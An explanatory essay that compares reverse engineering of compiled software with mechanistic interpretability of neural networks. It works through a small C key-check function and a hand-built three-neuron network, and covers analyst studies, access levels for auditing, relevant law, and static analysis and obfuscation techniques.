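# Reverse Engineering Software and Neural Networks: Methods, Tools and What Carries Over

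## Programs, trained networks and the meaning of "black box"

Reverse engineering means finding out how a finished thing works when its plans are missing. It began with hardware, when firms and armed forces took apart the products of their competitors and adversaries. In software, it is usually done by someone who has a program but not its source code, the text the programmers wrote, and needs to know what the program does before repairing it, replacing it or deciding whether it is malicious. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it, now also describe their work as reverse engineering. Many of their methods have older counterparts in software.

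The usual definition of reverse engineering comes from a taxonomy that Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross published in the magazine *IEEE Software* in 1990. *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*, from the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering, quotes it as the analysis of a system to identify its components and how they relate, and to create representations of the system "in another form or at a higher level ...". The definition does not require the analyst to alter or copy anything. *GRASP/Ada* (Cross, 1991), a report for NASA that includes a longer chapter written with Chikofsky and Charles May, calls reverse engineering a process of examination and uses "reengineering" for rebuilding the system afterwards.

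The chapter also borrows a scale of understanding from Harandi and Ning. An analyst may know a program's basic constructs, how they fit together, what the program does, or why it does that in the setting where people use it. Moving from structure to function takes a conceptual leap, as does moving from function to purpose. The code usually doesn't contain the reasons for a design decision, so the analyst has to infer them, which Cross says means guessing.

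In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe three steps of reverse engineering, which they consider the same for an engine, a piece of software or a network. The analyst breaks the object into parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests the hypotheses. If a test fails, either the hypotheses or the division into parts was wrong. They distinguish this from concept-based interpretability, in which the researcher starts with a concept and searches the network for a component that corresponds to it.

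### What a compiler throws away

A very small program is enough to show what goes missing. Take this function in the language C:

```c
/* returns 1 if the key is valid */
int check(unsigned int x) {
    unsigned int total = 3 * x + 5;
    return total == 26;
}
```

The input x is an unsigned 32-bit integer, which means a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The function returns 1 exactly when 3x + 5 = 26, and that happens for x = 7 and no other input. (Arithmetic on such integers wraps round to zero past the top of the range, like an odometer, and a wrap could in principle produce a second solution. Because 3 is odd, it doesn't.)

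A compiler translates this text into a binary, a file of machine instructions and data. The processor needs a multiplication, an addition, a comparison and somewhere to put the result, but not the comment or the name `total`. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that variable names, function names, comments and much of the type information are often missing from the compiled file or survive only in part. Compilation also turns conditionals and loops into jumps from one instruction to another, and a data structure may appear only as memory accesses at certain offsets.

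Developers deliberately remove some of the information that the compiler preserves. A fresh binary can carry a symbol table, which holds the names and addresses of functions and global variables, and debugging information, which maps instructions back to lines of source code. The program can run without either. Deleting them is called *stripping* the binary, and it is standard practice according to *SK2Decompile* (2025). In the paper's example, functions with names like `deadlock_search` and `change_victim` are left with labels derived from their memory addresses, which don't indicate what the functions do.

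Optimisation can destroy still more. Since 7 is the only input that passes `check`, a compiler is free to emit a plain comparison of x with 7, and then the numbers 3, 5 and 26 are gone as well. No amount of skill would recover them from such a binary, because a programmer who had simply written `x == 7` could have ended up with the same instructions. *Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (2026) traces the difficulty of recovering source code to this many-to-one character of compilation. The relation is untidy in the other direction too: *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* (2026), a survey of how analysts and machine-learning tools take binaries apart, notes that source code with one meaning yields very different binaries under different compilers, processors and optimisation settings. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a genre of survey in security research.)

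Decompilation translates a binary into readable higher-level code that should behave the same way. In general, therefore, it can't recover the original source code. Below, `check` means an unoptimised build, which keeps the arithmetic.

### What a network is made of

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a number, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function whose graph isn't a straight line. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Without such a function, any stack of neurons would reduce to a single weighted sum plus a constant.

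The multipliers and constants are the network's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the values the neurons produce on a given input, and they change from input to input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of an earlier layer as its inputs.

Here is a complete network, with one input, three neurons and one output:

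ReLU(3x − 22) − 2·ReLU(3x − 21) + ReLU(3x − 20)

All three neurons multiply x by 3, and they differ only in the constant. The output layer then combines their activations with the weights 1, −2 and 1. Three inputs, worked by hand:

| x | ReLU(3x − 22) | ReLU(3x − 21) | ReLU(3x − 20) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ReLU(−4) = 0 | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(−2) = 0 | 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 7 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
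| 8 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(3) = 3 | ReLU(4) = 4 | 2 − 6 + 4 = 0 |

Below 6, all three neurons output zero. Above 8, all three are positive, and the sum (3x − 22) − 2(3x − 21) + (3x − 20) cancels to zero. So the network gives the same answers as `check` on whole numbers, at least in exact arithmetic. It also accepts inputs that `check` can't take, such as x = 7.1, for which it returns 0.7.

Nobody trained this network. A person can pick its nine numbers by hand to put a spike at 7, and it is small enough to work through with a pencil, so it will make almost any method look better than it is. Success here therefore shows little about how a method would do on large models, though failure would be strong evidence against it.

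The large models in question are mostly transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer first turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a long list of numbers. This list passes through all the layers, and researchers call it the residual stream because each layer adds its results to the list instead of replacing it. Two kinds of component add to the stream, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and brings over a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons like the three above, often with a smoother curve in place of ReLU. At the end, the network converts the residual stream at the last position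 into a score for every token that might come next.

### Olah's table

In June 2022 Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, set programs and networks side by side. The table in Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* has these correspondences:

| Computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
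| Program binary | Network parameters (the weights) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, memory | Layer representation, activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron, feature direction |

The architecture is the fixed plan of layers and connections. The weights "run" on it much as instructions run on a processor. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons. In the small example, the nine numbers correspond to the machine code of `check`, and the three activations correspond to what the program holds in memory as it runs, such as the value of `total`.

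A programmer designs a program, whereas training finds a network's weights. Training starts from more or less random numbers, then repeatedly runs the network on examples and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The developers design that procedure but, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out, they don't typically decide the parameters' final values. Sharkey and colleagues add that in almost all cases the developers don't understand the resulting mechanisms.

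The names missing from a stripped binary once existed, and somebody once knew why the code compares a number with 26. A reverse engineer can therefore guess what a sensible programmer would have done and will often be right. An analyst can't rely on such guesses with a trained network, because its neurons never had names and no programmer chose its method. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People might do this with ordinary carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. The top level of the scale of understanding in Cross's chapter also looks different for networks, because an analyst can still ask what a component is good for, but there may be no design decision behind it to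 recover.

Olah takes the comparison seriously because a network has too many possible inputs to test one by one. `check` has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody will ever list what it does on those. This is known as the curse of dimensionality, where the space of inputs grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Ordinary software can have enormous input spaces too, but people can understand it because the code describes the program's behaviour on every input without listing the inputs. The line `3 * x + 5` covers all 4.3 billion cases at once. The weights of a network are likewise a finite description of everything the network does, "if we can somehow understand them".

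Olah considers other ways round the problem, such as studying toy networks with few inputs, or studying a large network only near a single input. Saliency maps do roughly the latter when they mark the pixels that mattered for one image. Olah was also once quite invested in the idea that only realistic inputs matter, and that these are a tiny part of the whole space, but gave it up because realistic inputs still vary in too many ways. For example, an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side of the frame.

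The argument shows that a description of manageable size exists, but leaves open whether a person can read it. Code is readable partly because people wrote it in pieces that can be thought about separately. For Olah, understanding a network depends on whether its activations also break up into such pieces, as a program's memory breaks up into variables. He expects interpreting a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

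### Sealed boxes and unread ones

People call both binaries and networks "black boxes", but the phrase covers two situations that have little to do with each other. It can mean that people outside a system can observe only its inputs and outputs. It can also mean that every part of the system is visible but nobody has understood what is in it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws nearly the same line, defining a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. A model can meet one condition without the other. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites a proprietary tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, whose documentation indicates that it isn't too complicated to follow. "Unread" is a weaker description than "too complicated for any human", and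 it seems better here because researchers are still trying to find out whether a given network is beyond human comprehension. Many binaries also looked hopeless until someone studied them closely.

Most binaries are unread boxes, and so are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A model behind an API, an interface through which customers send and receive text, is sealed to those customers. It is still an unread box to the company that runs it, which holds every weight and can record every activation. Outside experts given the same access would have the same problem as the developers.

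How much an analyst can see of a system depends on access, which is usually divided into three levels. At the lowest, black-box access, the analyst can only send inputs and see outputs. At the highest, white-box access, the analyst has the binary, or the network's weights and activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the levels as cumulative, so white-box access includes everything below it. It separately defines "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, source code, documentation and logs. For software, the parallel would be the original source, the design documents and the developers' correspondence.

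Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, but writers define it differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term for access to some, but not all, of a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, uses it for an investigator who has the logs, the prompts and the records of an AI agent's actions but not the weights. The typical case is a firm that has built a product on another company's model. The forensics paper also defines white-box access more broadly than other sources do, including the training data and the pipeline that produced the model. Somebody who has only downloaded an open-weight model would therefore have white-box access under the auditing definition but not under the forensic one. Two claims about "grey-box" methods may not be comparable if they use different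 definitions.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that external researchers often have only black-box access to deployed systems, while internal teams may see everything. It adds that competition is making companies more restrictive, with partial exceptions such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that when independent organisations test a model before its release, they have rarely been given access more than a few weeks before launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes matching the level of access to the risk. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while grey-box access might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. The proposal ties its three levels to the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls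 for.

The methods an analyst can use depend on their access to the system. With only black-box access to `check`, an analyst who tries a million random inputs will almost certainly see a million zeros, so outputs alone can reveal little about the condition it tests. An analyst who has the binary can read that condition in the code.

### Four modes of binary analysis

Reverse engineers have had decades to develop methods for reading binaries. *AI-Augmented Binary Reversing*, which draws on 246 papers published since 2015, divides conventional practice into four modes.

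The analyst starts with triage, a deliberately shallow look at the file's header, the libraries it calls, any readable text inside it and statistics of its bytes. The purpose is to decide what sort of program it is and where to spend time. For `check`, triage would take a minute, because it is a tiny function that uses neither files nor the network.

Static analysis studies the program without running it. It includes translating bytes into instructions, finding where functions begin and end, mapping the possible paths through the code, and decompiling. It can reach code that may never run while the program is being observed. But it has to approximate, and compiler optimisation, jumps to addresses computed at run time, and deliberate obfuscation make the results less certain. On `check`, static analysis recovers the condition 3x + 5 = 26.

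In dynamic analysis, the analyst runs the program and records the instructions it executes, the values in memory and its requests to the operating system. When `check` runs on 6, the value 23 appears just before the comparison, which fails. This is solid evidence about the input 6, but it doesn't show what `check` does with inputs the analyst hasn't run.

The survey calls the remaining mode security testing, which is too narrow a name. In this mode, the analyst changes inputs, program states or the conditions along a path to test a hypothesis about the program. Fuzzing and symbolic execution both belong here. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and keeps those that reveal something new. Symbolic execution runs the program on unknowns in place of values and passes the resulting conditions to a solver. For example, given the condition that the comparison in `check` succeeds, a solver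 returns x = 7. The distinction between this mode and dynamic analysis is not entirely sharp. The survey contrasts observing with intervening, yet it classifies branch forcing, in which the analyst pushes a program down a path it would not have taken, as dynamic analysis.

Analysts move back and forth between the modes. Malware often arrives packed, with its real code compressed or encrypted until the program starts, so static analysis finds almost nothing. A trace of the running program may then expose the unpacked code, which the analyst can study with static analysis. A failed test also leads the analyst to revise an earlier guess about where a value comes from or what type it has. According to the survey, practical work still relies heavily on human experts to reconcile the evidence from these sources, which is often incomplete and ambiguous.

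## How professional reverse engineers work

Most people who reverse engineer software for a living work in security. Malware analysts take hostile programs apart to learn what they do and how to recognise them next time. Vulnerability researchers look for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, ideally before an attacker finds them. Outside security, a developer may reverse engineer for interoperability, so that a program can open another company's files or run on its hardware when the company has never published the details. Some organisations also reverse engineer old programs that they still depend on but whose source code they have lost.

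The programs that reverse engineers study are usually far too big to read in full, so much of the skill is deciding what to ignore. Researchers have only recently started to measure how they do this.

### From overview to experiment

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners with at least three years' experience. Each picked a program they had recently worked on and retraced their work in the same tools, usually while sharing their screen, as the interviewer asked about each decision. Malware analysts and vulnerability hunters worked in much the same way, in three phases.

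The first is an overview. Fifteen of the 16 began by listing the readable text in the program and the functions it calls from libraries and the operating system. Seven ran the program to see what it did. One of the seven saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version, found nowhere to type an access code, and guessed that the program checked its licence over the web. He then searched the code for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the licence check nearby.

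In the next step, sub-component scanning, the analyst skims the promising functions for beacons, which are recognisable patterns that suggest what a piece of code does. One participant saw the addresses of several well-known websites, followed by attempts to connect to each, and concluded that the malware was testing for an internet connection. Constants can also be beacons. The hashing algorithm MD5 starts from fixed numbers, so an analyst who finds them in a binary can identify the algorithm by searching for them online. The 3, 5 and 26 in `check` are not distinctive enough to serve as beacons. Programmers reading source code also rely on beacons, but earlier research found that they struggle when variable names are scrambled. Reverse engineers often have no names to begin with, so they use things like the shape of a loop or the instructions a compiler tends to choose.

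Scanning produces specific questions, which analysts answer with focused experiments. Thirteen participants ran the program under chosen conditions, most of them in a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows its memory. One participant thought an encryption routine in a piece of malware was probably Blowfish, a published algorithm. He downloaded an open-source version and ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the malware's author had modified the algorithm. Participants read code line by line only as a last resort, for a few simple lines or for programs that were difficult to run, and Votipka and colleagues saw nobody read more than 50 lines that way.

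The answers guide further scanning and raise new questions, so analysts repeat the last two phases until they have what they need. They generally start with static methods and finish with dynamic ones. Most exceptions have practical reasons. One participant, who was working on the firmware of a cheap camera, kept using the disassembler because setting up an emulator would have taken too long.

These practitioners were retracing finished jobs and already knew which leads had been useful, so the phases may look tidier than they were the first time. In *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad (2022) had experienced analysts search a small binary for a vulnerability without running it. The process was again highly iterative, but there was little agreement between analysts about the order of the steps.

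### What faster people skip

Interviews can't show whether any of this makes a person faster. In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) recorded what 72 people looked at while they worked on two small stripped binaries. One was a server that printed a success message once three clients had connected. The other printed the message when given the right command and a sorted list of at least four numbers. Participants had to work out the required input from the disassembled code alone, with no decompiler or debugger. To track their attention, the study's website blurred everything except the basic block under the mouse pointer. A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor always executes from top to bottom, with any jump at the end.

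The 33 experts took 92 minutes on average to finish both binaries, and the 39 novices took 340. But part of that gap is guaranteed, because Mantovani and colleagues sorted people into the two groups by finishing time. They had asked everyone how often they reverse engineered binaries, and they set the cut-off at 172 minutes, the slowest time among those who answered "often" or "usually". Anyone who finished within that time counted as an expert and everyone else as a novice, whatever they had answered.

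The answers to the question don't have this problem, and they show the same trend. People in the lowest of the four frequency groups averaged 301 minutes, the next two groups averaged 233 and 86, and the three people in the highest group averaged 40. Practice seems to go with speed, but in the rest of the results it is safer to read "expert" as "fast".

The two binaries had 155 basic blocks between them, of which 94 mattered for the solution. The median expert never opened 24 of the 155, while the median novice skipped only 6. Experts also dismissed about 22% of blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. The median expert still opened 131 blocks, at least 37 of which were irrelevant. In the second binary, both groups spent between 8% and 9% of their time on functions irrelevant to the solution. Mantovani and colleagues had expected the experts to do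 better there. They attribute the result to novices being so slow on the hard parts that the time they wasted looked small in proportion.

Some people started at the program's main function and followed the calls forward, while others found the code that printed the success message and worked backwards. Some followed each chain of calls to its end before looking at the next. None of these strategies was significantly faster than the others, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. The only approach unique to novices was reading the functions one after another, regardless of how they were connected.

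The fastest experts didn't survey the code first either, which doesn't quite fit the overview phase that Votipka and colleagues describe. But a program this small hardly needs a survey, and the blurred screen made it harder to glance around. Five of the 16 practitioners in the interviews also said they skip the overview when it is obvious where the interesting behaviour starts.

### Writing the program back

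A person can find the right input without understanding the whole program. In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) set the stricter task of writing source code that compiles to exactly the same instructions as the original. They ran a 24-hour online contest with 23 small programs in five languages. The contest's website compiled each submission and showed, usually within two seconds, where its instructions differed from the target's. Of the 188 people who submitted anything, 91 matched at least one program exactly, and together the contestants matched all but one of the programs.

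The 35,530 submissions show that people usually began by writing stubs, bare outlines of functions with the right names and types, and then worked on one function until it matched or they got stuck. In the four languages that the researchers could analyse, 82% of the edits that compiled changed only one function. The average edit changed about five lines and improved the match by 1.5%. Each edit was a small hypothesis, such as "this loop was a `while`" or "this variable was an integer", which people could test by compiling the code and checking the match.

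Burk and colleagues see the same phases in the contest as in the interviews. The resemblance is convincing for focused experimentation but less so for the other phases, because much of the overview was already done. The contest specified which functions to write, left the function names in the binaries and used the original compiler and settings. Automatic decompilers were of limited help. For the C programs, almost a fifth of the attempts at a function included a submission that clearly resembled a decompiler's output, but only 6% of attempts reached a perfect match with such code, and none did for the other languages.

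An exact match also requires work that has little to do with understanding. Contestants whose code passed all the behaviour tests well before the end reached that point, on average, after 60% of their time, and spent the rest trying to make the compiler's output match. The leading team failed to match the remaining program partly because it had explicitly set a variable to zero at the start, which changed how the Go compiler used the processor's registers (its small set of fast storage slots). But correct behaviour can be too lenient a standard. Given the unoptimised build of `check`, a contestant could submit `return x == 7;` and pass every possible behaviour test without noticing the multiplication.

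### Yona's shortcuts

Professionals rarely want a complete reconstruction, according to Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, wrote up a call with Yona in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of notes from December 2022 for people who study neural networks. Yona thought it was a massive waste of time to try to turn the whole binary back into source code, which Nanda had imagined was the goal. Binaries can run to hundreds of megabytes, and the analyst wants to understand the part that matters while translating as few instructions as possible.

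Yona's main technique is to run the program on many inputs, guess what it might be doing, and then look for an input on which two of the guesses would give different results. Yona comes up with guesses by trying to think like the programmer, in C rather than in registers, and asking what a reasonable way to build the program would have been. For example, a program that handles images probably has to decompress them, and decompression involves a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare in most other code. If the analyst finds a block full of such multiplication, and the code that reads image files calls it, the block is very likely the decompressor. The call alone would be weak evidence.

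The underlying habit is to assume that a shortcut exists and look for it. To find where Photoshop checks its serial number, for example, Yona would set a breakpoint, an instruction to pause, on every call that opens a pop-up window, and then enter a wrong number. The breakpoint that triggers identifies the relevant pop-up, and the list of functions running at that moment leads back to the check. An analyst could find `check` this way inside any program that reports a bad key, and would need to read its arithmetic only after finding it. Yona also gives each idea a time limit, because it is hard to tell while pursuing an approach whether it is a dead end or close to working. When the time is up, Yona moves on to the next most promising idea and may come back later.

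In this account, beginners get lost in details such as which value moves where, and a mentor helps most by showing them that it is fine to guess and move on. Mantovani and colleagues' figures on skipped blocks fit this reasonably well.

When the notes appeared on the forum LessWrong, Florian Magin, who had spent three years at a research institute automating reverse engineering, replied that they left out the tools. An analyst can skip and guess because software such as IDA, Ghidra or Binary Ninja has already analyzed the binary, sometimes for hours, mapping the possible paths and translating the instructions into something close to C. Those programs took decades to develop, and Magin doubts that manual reverse engineering would be feasible without them. Another commenter worried that experts forget how much detail they had to master before they could ignore it. Yona doesn't really disagree,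 and considers it necessary to understand registers and loops but a mistake never to move beyond them.

### A comparison with AI agents

Some of these habits may have more to do with human memory than with binaries. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans vs. Machines* by giving nine language models two small binaries, "RPC" and "Secrets", that 48 people had already analysed for *Decompiling the synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026). The people and the models all worked in IDA without running the programs, and their write-ups of what they had understood were scored out of seven. Three of the models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, did about as well as the ten best people.

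| | RPC, ten best people | RPC, three best models | Secrets, ten best people | Secrets, three best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 7 | 6.7 | 6.6 to 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 to 6.2 |
| Average time in minutes | 75.0 | 10.5 | 46.6 | 11.1 |
| Moves that jump to a function not linked by a call (median) | 7% | 82% | 31% | 74% |
| Views of a function already seen (median) | 86% | 8% | 77% | 6% |

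People followed function calls and kept returning to code they had already read, while the models jumped around, read nearly everything once and rarely went back. In the best runs, the models also renamed nothing and wrote no comments, although they had tools for both. By contrast, 14 of the 16 practitioners interviewed renamed variables as they went. People label and reread code because they can't hold a whole program in their heads, but a model can often fit a small program into its context window, the text it can take into account at once.

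That stops working as programs grow. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries, and the output for 39% of the Windows applications was too long even for a million-token window. The test also used only two binaries, and their source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it. The other six models did much worse, and two of them scored zero on every attempt at RPC. Still, the result suggests that analysts go back over code and annotate it to cope with limited memory, and that a different kind of analyst might not need to. *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), presented at the practitioners' conference Recon, argues more modestly that models don't perfectly understand deliberately obscured code, but can now operate the real tools and combine the results faster than a person.

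### Which habits suit a neural network

Prioritising carries over most easily to neural networks. Researchers can find out how a language model does one task without explaining the whole model. Nanda already saw much of the work as locating the parts that matter for a particular behaviour, and by 2025 had moved away from the hope of reverse engineering whole models.

It is harder to know what to skip in a neural network, though. An expert reading code can quickly dismiss a block that obviously prints an error message or that the program never reaches on the path of interest. In a standard transformer, every layer runs on every input, so there are no unused branches to set aside. A quick glance can also mislead. In the small network from the previous section, the three neurons have activations of 2, 3 and 4 at x = 8. An analyst who assumed that the largest activation matters most would start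 with the third neuron and might correctly conclude that it pushes the output up. But the output is 0 because the second neuron's contribution of −6 cancels the contributions of the other two, so the analyst needs to look at all three neurons to explain it.

Guessing and testing works at least as well on networks as on programs. Suppose one analyst thinks the small network detects numbers of 7 or more, and another thinks it detects only 7. Both guesses predict 0 for the input 6 and 1 for the input 7, but for 8 the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0, so testing 8 distinguishes them. With white-box access, the analyst can also change any number inside the network and run it again, without the problem of camera firmware that won't start on a desktop computer.

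A trained network has no programmer whose thinking an analyst could retrace. The nearest substitute is knowledge of what training tends to produce. To build this knowledge, Nanda suggests training the simplest possible toy model that shows the behaviour of interest and working out how it does so. Researchers would then extract a pattern that identifies the mechanism, which would be a beacon, and search the large model for it. Magin tentatively offers induction heads as a first example. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next.

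This is a weak substitute, at least so far. MD5's constants identify it because its designers published them and every implementation has to use the same ones. Two networks can solve the same task in different ways, and a toy model may have found a method that the large model didn't, which is presumably why Nanda counts a match only as non-rigorous evidence. As Magin points out, a compiler typically keeps one copy of a function and calls it from many places, so an analyst who has identified it once can recognise it everywhere. A network probably doesn't reuse a single copy this way, and may repeat the same function in several places. Yona adds that programs usually represent their inputs in standard ways that are easy to find, while finding the representations in a network is much of the work. Reverse engineers also train on practice problems with known answers, but for networks somebody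 has to build those problems first.

### What the law and contracts allow

It is hard to take a program apart without copying it, so the law on reverse engineering is mostly copyright law. The leading American case is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade, a games company, had disassembled the code in Sega's cartridges to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. A federal appeals court held that this was fair use, because Accolade had a legitimate reason to want the functional details, which copyright doesn't protect, and disassembly was the only way to get them.

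Under the European Union's Software Directive, first adopted in 1991 and reissued in 2009, a lawful user may observe, study and test a running program to work out the ideas behind it. They may also decompile it where this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it. A contract can't remove either right. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors, within limits that the contract may set.

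In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids people to break a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It has a permanent exception for interoperability, and every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary ones. The current temporary exemptions, which run from October 2024 to October 2027, cover good-faith security research. Researchers also asked for an exemption to study generative AI models for bias and other untrustworthy behaviour, but the Librarian refused. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles they described came mainly from sources such as suspended accounts and terms of service, which an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't remove.

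Those terms matter most for models behind an API. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, forbid customers to reverse engineer their services, and American courts have enforced similar clauses in software licences, for instance in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). The European directive is of little help to API customers, because it protects people who have the right to use a copy of a program, and they never receive one. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no technical protection to bypass and only has to consider the licence. It is still unsettled whether trained weights legally count as a computer program, or whether copyright covers them at all.

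## Reading code and weights without running them

Static analysis turns a program's bytes into something a person can read without running the program, which also makes it the safest way to approach malware. Tools do this in a series of steps, each using the results of the one before, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong.

### From bytes to C

The tool first parses the file. An executable begins with a header that specifies the processor, the address where execution starts and which parts of the file hold code or data. The file usually also lists the library functions the program calls, and their names tend to survive stripping because the operating system needs them to connect the program to its libraries.

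Disassembly then translates the code bytes into instructions. Here is `check` for a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, with the bytes on the left:

```
6B C7 03    imul  eax, edi, 3    ; eax = x * 3
83 C0 05    add   eax, 5         ; eax = eax + 5
83 F8 1A    cmp   eax, 26        ; compare eax with 26
0F 94 C0    sete  al             ; al = 1 if equal, otherwise 0
0F B6 C0    movzx eax, al        ; widen the answer to 32 bits
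C3          ret                  ; return eax
```

On Linux, x arrives in the register `edi` and the answer leaves in `eax`. (An actual unoptimised build would also copy x and `total` to memory and back. The listing omits those instructions.)

x86 instructions vary in length from one byte to fifteen, and nothing in the file marks where each one starts. A disassembler that starts one byte late reads `C7 03 83 C0 05 83` as a valid instruction that writes a large number to memory. It then decodes the rest of the function incorrectly and misses the `ret` at the end.

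Disassemblers use two basic methods to find where each instruction begins. A linear sweep decodes one instruction after another from the first byte of the code to the last. This is simple and covers everything, but compilers sometimes place data among the code, and the sweep decodes that as instructions too. Recursive traversal starts where the program starts and follows every jump and call, so it skips data that no path leads to. It can miss code when the program computes a jump's address as it runs, because the tool may not be able to work out the destination. Interactive tools mostly use recursive traversal, then search the gaps for byte patterns that typically begin a function.

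Next, the tool groups the instructions into basic blocks and draws an arrow from each block to every block that could run immediately after it. The result is the control-flow graph, in which an `if` appears as a fork and a loop as an arrow back to an earlier block. `check` has no jumps, so its graph is a single block.

The instructions themselves are still awkward to analyse, because many have side effects. For example, `cmp` leaves `eax` alone and records its result in flags, single bits that `sete` then reads. Lifting translates the instructions into an intermediate language, which has a few simple operations and spells out the side effects. The same analysis then works for every processor. Lifted, `check` looks roughly like this:

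```
t1 = x * 3
t2 = t1 + 5
zero_flag = (t2 == 26)
result = zero_flag
```

Data-flow analysis connects each use of a value to the place that set it. The tool can then discard values that nothing uses (`add` sets flags as well, but `cmp` overwrites them) and substitute the others into one expression. Finally, structuring turns the forks and loops of the graph into `if` and `while` statements. A decompiler would print something like this:

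```c
int FUN_00101129(int param_1) {
    return param_1 * 3 + 5 == 0x1a;
}
```

The condition is still there, since `0x1a` is 26 in hexadecimal. The names and the comment are gone. The fact that x was unsigned is also lost, because the processor uses the same instructions for signed and unsigned integers here.

Decompilers do worse on longer functions. *LLM4Decompile* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two nested `for` loops became a `do`-`while` loop inside an infinite `while` loop. The array access `num[i]` became `*(float *)(param_2 + (long)local_24 * 4)`, which calculates the memory address explicitly.

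Analysts do most of this work with three programs. IDA Pro is a commercial disassembler that dates from the early 1990s and has an optional decompiler. It lets analysts correct its mistakes and add names and types. Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released for free in 2019, includes a decompiler for many kinds of processor and translates the machine code for all of them into one intermediate language. Binary Ninja, also commercial, displays code at several levels between assembly and C, and analysts can write scripts that work on any of these levels.

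### What static tools can't recover

Compilation discards some of the original, and even a better tool couldn't always tell whether a given byte will ever run as part of an instruction. If a tool could do this, it could also tell whether any program finishes. An analyst would add an unused instruction after the program's end, make the program jump there when it would otherwise finish, and use the tool to check whether that instruction ever runs. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

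This result covers all possible programs, but ordinary compiled code rarely contains the most difficult cases. Tools therefore use approximations, which are often right. However, programmers who don't want anyone to read their code can deliberately write it so that the approximations fail.

Packing hides a program's code until the program starts. A static tool can disassemble the small unpacking routine, but the rest of the file looks like random data. Triage often reveals packing, because compressed bytes are unusually evenly distributed and the list of library functions is suspiciously short. To read the code, the analyst has to reimplement the unpacking routine or run the program and let it unpack itself.

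Obfuscation leaves the code in view but makes it hard to follow. In control-flow flattening, an obfuscator cuts a function into pieces and puts them all inside one loop, where a variable determines which piece runs next. Applied to `check`, it might give this:

```c
int check(unsigned int x) {
    unsigned int total, result, state = 7;
    while (1) {
        switch (state) {
            case 4: result = (total == 26); state = 9; break;
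            case 7: total = 3 * x + 5;      state = 4; break;
            case 9: return result;
        }
    }
}
```

In the control-flow graph, every piece now seems able to follow every other, and the real order depends on the values of `state`. A reader can still trace that order when there are three pieces and the values are plain numbers, but it takes much longer when there are hundreds of pieces and the program calculates the values.

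Bogus control flow adds branches that never run. An obfuscator could wrap the body of `check` in a test of whether x(x + 1) is even, with meaningless code for the case where it isn't. One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so the test always succeeds, but a tool that doesn't prove this has to treat the meaningless code as code that might run.

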